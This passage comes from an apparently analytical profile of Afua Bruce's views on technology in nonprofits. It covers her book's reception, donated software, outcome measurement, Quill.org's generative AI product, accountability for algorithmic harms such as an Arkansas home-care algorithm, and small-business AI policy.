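The charity's system would also have made it harder to ignore a request quietly. But a right to make requests is weaker than a right to decide, and Bruce does not say who made the final decision when requests conflicted.

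Sample Ward and Bruce say the platform freed staff from daily logistics to plan the expansion, and the charity now works in eight cities. Their summary includes no figures for food delivered or hours saved. The platform probably helped, but more donations or volunteers could also explain the expansion.

### How readers received the book

Clare Walsh recommended the book as a source of ideas and examples in her review for the Institute of Analytics, an association for data professionals (*The Tech that comes next*, 2022). She thought its main lesson was that talking to the community matters, and she had no real criticism. getAbstract, a book-summary service, rated it 8 out of 10 (*The Tech That Comes Next*).

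Ordinary readers were more divided. The book's 25 Goodreads ratings average 3.4 stars. Twelve are four or five stars, but the most common rating is two stars, given by eight readers. The written comments are mostly favourable, so it is unclear what the less impressed readers disliked. One reader who enjoyed the book found it "a bit wonky" and thought some parts were not so relevant to him. He took from it that outsiders should stop talking about building a community's capacity, since communities already have plenty, and should add whatever is missing.

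### Good causes and donated software

In her 2026 interview, Bruce admitted that she uses the phrase "tech for good" as a shortcut and will probably keep using it. She objects to the assumption, which often comes with the phrase, that an organisation with a good mission, such as housing or feeding people, must also have good software. A housing charity's database can be as badly secured as anyone else's, and a leak could do more damage there because the charity's clients have more to lose. The youth diversion records in Los Angeles, which Bruce's program at New America worked on, carried this kind of risk. She would reserve the phrase for technology designed with security, privacy and its effects on people in mind.

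She also applies this to business, arguing that any company with many users affects society, whether or not it calls itself a social impact organisation.

Donated software is a more practical problem. A nonprofit accepts a product that a company installs cheaply or for free, then takes others from more companies on similar terms. Later, maintenance costs rise, and the nonprofit has to find money it did not need at the start. The products may not work together, so it may have to build more software to connect them. It also has to keep everything updated to stay secure. Sample Ward and Bruce had seen the beginning of this in 2020, when technology companies offered nonprofits free or discounted products during the pandemic, usually with fine print saying the offer was temporary.

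Bruce knows that few nonprofits can turn down help. She blames part of the problem on donors who want almost all their money to go to programs, and on nonprofits that accept this. She calls it an "extreme misunderstanding" of budgets to think that money spent on salaries and technology is not going to people. Clients who struggle with a clunky system may not come back, and looking after clients now includes looking after their data. She points out that private companies spend more on technology than the 10 percent or so that some nonprofits allow for all overhead.

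She is right that a very low overhead target can make a charity worse at its job. The comparison with private companies is less convincing, because customers or shareholders eventually complain if a company wastes money on software, while a charity's clients usually pay nothing and have little say. Donors still need some way to tell useful spending from waste.

### Why a good prediction is not enough

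Bruce advises measuring what happens to people. She took her example from a TED talk by Catherine Nakalembe of the University of Maryland, who uses AI and many kinds of data to predict droughts, mostly in eastern Africa. Nakalembe remarked that she had never seen a drought prediction put a water pump in the ground. Researchers can keep making the forecast more accurate, but someone still has to turn it into a usable recommendation, and someone has to act on it. Otherwise, Bruce says, the researchers have solved "maybe half the problem".

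Bruce wants organisations to keep their technical measures and also measure results. A mental health charity might track how fast it answers emails, but it should also count how many people receive services and how many say they feel better afterward. These are clearly better measures than email speed, but some people would have felt better anyway, so the charity would need a comparison group to measure its own effect.

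She also wants technical staff and program staff to plan together. At many nonprofits, IT is half of one person's job, and even those with a strong technical team often make technology decisions separately from their other decisions.

### Teams, infrastructure and narrative

Bruce has divided an organisation's work into people, process and technology, as consultants often do. *Afua Bruce at the Global Nonprofit Leaders Summit* (Devi Thomas, 2024), Microsoft's summary of her keynote, has almost the same list. By 2026 she had changed the list to teams, infrastructure and narrative, and she says organisations shape responsible AI by what they invest in these three areas.

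Teams are an organisation's people, including contractors and the community members it serves. Infrastructure combines process and technology. She is particularly interested in infrastructure that a whole sector can share, so that each organisation only has to adapt it to its own work. DataKind tried to build such infrastructure with its data-quality tests.

The new part of Bruce's argument is about narrative. She thinks most popular stories about generative AI are about profit, and that people now believe they have to join one of about five companies, or start their own, to have any effect on the world. She wants nonprofits to talk more about what they have achieved and how they did it. She hopes this will attract investment, though she doubts that venture capital is the right source.

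This is probably the hardest of the three to justify to a charity with little money, and Bruce acknowledges that many lack the time for it. It could also encourage them to publicise only their successes. She wants organisations to share what failed too, but suggests they start with smaller audiences, where they can be more candid. Her larger worry, she told All Tech Is Human, is that without lasting funding, responsible technology will produce many short-term successes but few large, long-term ones.

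### Between refusing AI and expecting it to fix everything

Bruce once volunteered for a group that taught literacy in homeless and domestic violence shelters. On a 9 p.m. call, she watched her co-leader add up a row in Excel by clicking one cell after another. After he had spent fifteen minutes on it, she offered to do it in one. He told her the work was a labour of love and they should accept that.

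She tells this story about people who treat inefficiency as a sign of devotion. She does not object to productivity as long as it helps an organisation serve more people or serve them better.

She has also met the opposite attitude in well-meaning callers who, over the past year, have offered her a lot of money for AI to "solve the nonprofit sector". When she asks what type of AI they mean, which nonprofits, and whom they have talked to, they still answer that AI can solve nonprofits. She places the responsible course somewhere between these callers and the man with the spreadsheet. Sometimes it doesn't involve AI, and she says many organisations have recently made a big difference by updating their contact databases or the platforms that connect volunteers with staff.

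In *Preventing Harm Amidst the AI Hype* (2025), an episode of the legal-aid podcast Talk Justice, Bruce described what she asks an organisation that is considering AI. She starts with its mission, because she often finds that people have heard from donors, the board and vendors and lost sight of why the organisation exists. She then asks whether it can afford the full cost, including training staff and retraining them whenever the tool changes. Lastly, she asks what it will tell its staff and clients, and whether it can bear the risk, since it may be liable if it acts on something the AI made up.

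### Quill.org

Her main example of doing this well is Quill.org, a nonprofit that makes educational software. It already used an older kind of AI and wanted to switch to generative AI. Several large philanthropies paid for the work.

Quill had its council of teachers create a large amount of training data. Bruce says this made the system's responses better and more realistic than training on the internet as a whole. Quill then tested the product internally, by hand and automatically, and with teachers and customers before releasing it widely. Bruce stresses that this took a lot of time, money and expertise.

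She describes Quill as developing its product from scratch, but it probably didn't train a whole language model that way. On Talk Justice, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School put the training data for GPT-3, an early large model, at about a trillion words, compared with about 22 million in the entire US Code. A council of teachers could not write anything close to a trillion words, but it could write enough good examples to adapt an existing model to the classroom. Porcaro says some developers build specialised legal tools this way.

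The teachers' work would still be just as valuable, because they know what a useful comment on a student's answer looks like. Developers can also use their examples to see when the system gets a comment wrong.

Bruce says the finished product has "great success metrics", but she gave no figures and did not say whether the metrics measured learning. She has worked with Quill and is openly enthusiastic about it, so she is not a neutral judge. The example is better evidence that a nonprofit with enough money can develop AI carefully than that students learn more from the result. Quill had the backing of several big philanthropies, which most nonprofits lack.

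### Who should answer for AI's mistakes?

When the host of Talk Justice asked whether AI systems deserve people's trust, Bruce compared them to phones, which people use even though the software is imperfect and needs constant updates. But because people choose the data, the limits on what a system can learn and the decisions it will influence, she put the responsibility on those who design AI and decide how to use it, rather than on individual users.

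A case from another guest, Kevin De Liban, shows the weakness of the phone comparison. In January 2016, when he was a legal aid lawyer in Arkansas, he and his colleagues got more than two dozen calls from disabled people whose home care the state had cut. Some went from eight hours a day to four or five, although their conditions had not improved. People got bedsores because nobody was there to turn them. When they asked why their hours had been cut, the nurses who assessed them said it was the computer. The state had started using an algorithm to set the hours, and it took three years of lawsuits and public campaigning to get rid of it.

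De Liban's clients hadn't chosen the algorithm and could not switch it off, unlike people who choose their own phones and are mostly the ones who suffer from the faults. He thinks asking people to trust AI means asking them to accept more risk, and that whoever sells or uses a system should have to prove it is worth using.

Bruce's conclusion about responsibility fits the Arkansas case well, but her questions for organisations are less suited to it because they work best when the people in charge want to help and might be making a mistake. De Liban pointed out that AI can also do harm when it works properly, if the purpose is to cut benefits. People whose benefits are cut need a way to challenge the decision, which good advice to the agency won't give them.

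Bruce suggested that funders who support many similar, well-meaning organisations could pay for independent evaluations and audits of AI tools, and for accounts of what worked and what didn't. Legal clinics, for example, are busy and seldom know how to evaluate AI, so it makes little sense for each to do it alone. Porcaro was auditing a tool at Legal Aid of North Carolina, checking whether its answers were correct and whether the organisation should have deployed it at all.

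Bruce also thought developers could make AI more accessible by building smaller models for specific tasks, such as helping farmers in East Africa decide when to plant. She mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a model built with less computing power, as a sign that other approaches were possible. A month later, *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025) warned that DeepSeek was affordable but offered little security and arguably almost no privacy. Bruce seems to have admired DeepSeek's efficiency without recommending the product.

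### Small businesses and AI policy

Bruce comes closest to a policy proposal on AI in the article with Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House. They cite United Nations figures that micro, small and medium-size businesses account for 90 percent of businesses and 60 to 70 percent of employment. Small businesses may be unable to compete if they ignore AI, but may expose their customers' data and their own intellectual property if they adopt it carelessly.

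Stewart Gloster and Bruce want large companies, especially the leading AI providers, to pay for training and support. Their best argument is that this would be in the companies' own interest, because small businesses are their suppliers, partners and customers, and an attacker who gets into a small firm may also find a way into a big one. They suggest expanding the Cyber Readiness Institute, a company-backed nonprofit that gives small businesses free security tools, or copying it for AI. They also want nonprofits and other civil society groups to help assess products and audit systems.

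All of this is voluntary, and a large AI company might well do less than the authors hope, because its competitors would share the benefit. The authors do not say what should happen in that case. They also ask for systems that are "free of bias" without explaining how a small business would check for it.

Bruce favours changing some laws. According to its publisher, *The Tech That Comes Next* gives examples of privacy, security and data laws that should do more to protect vulnerable people. She does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic AI risk or on any specific AI law.
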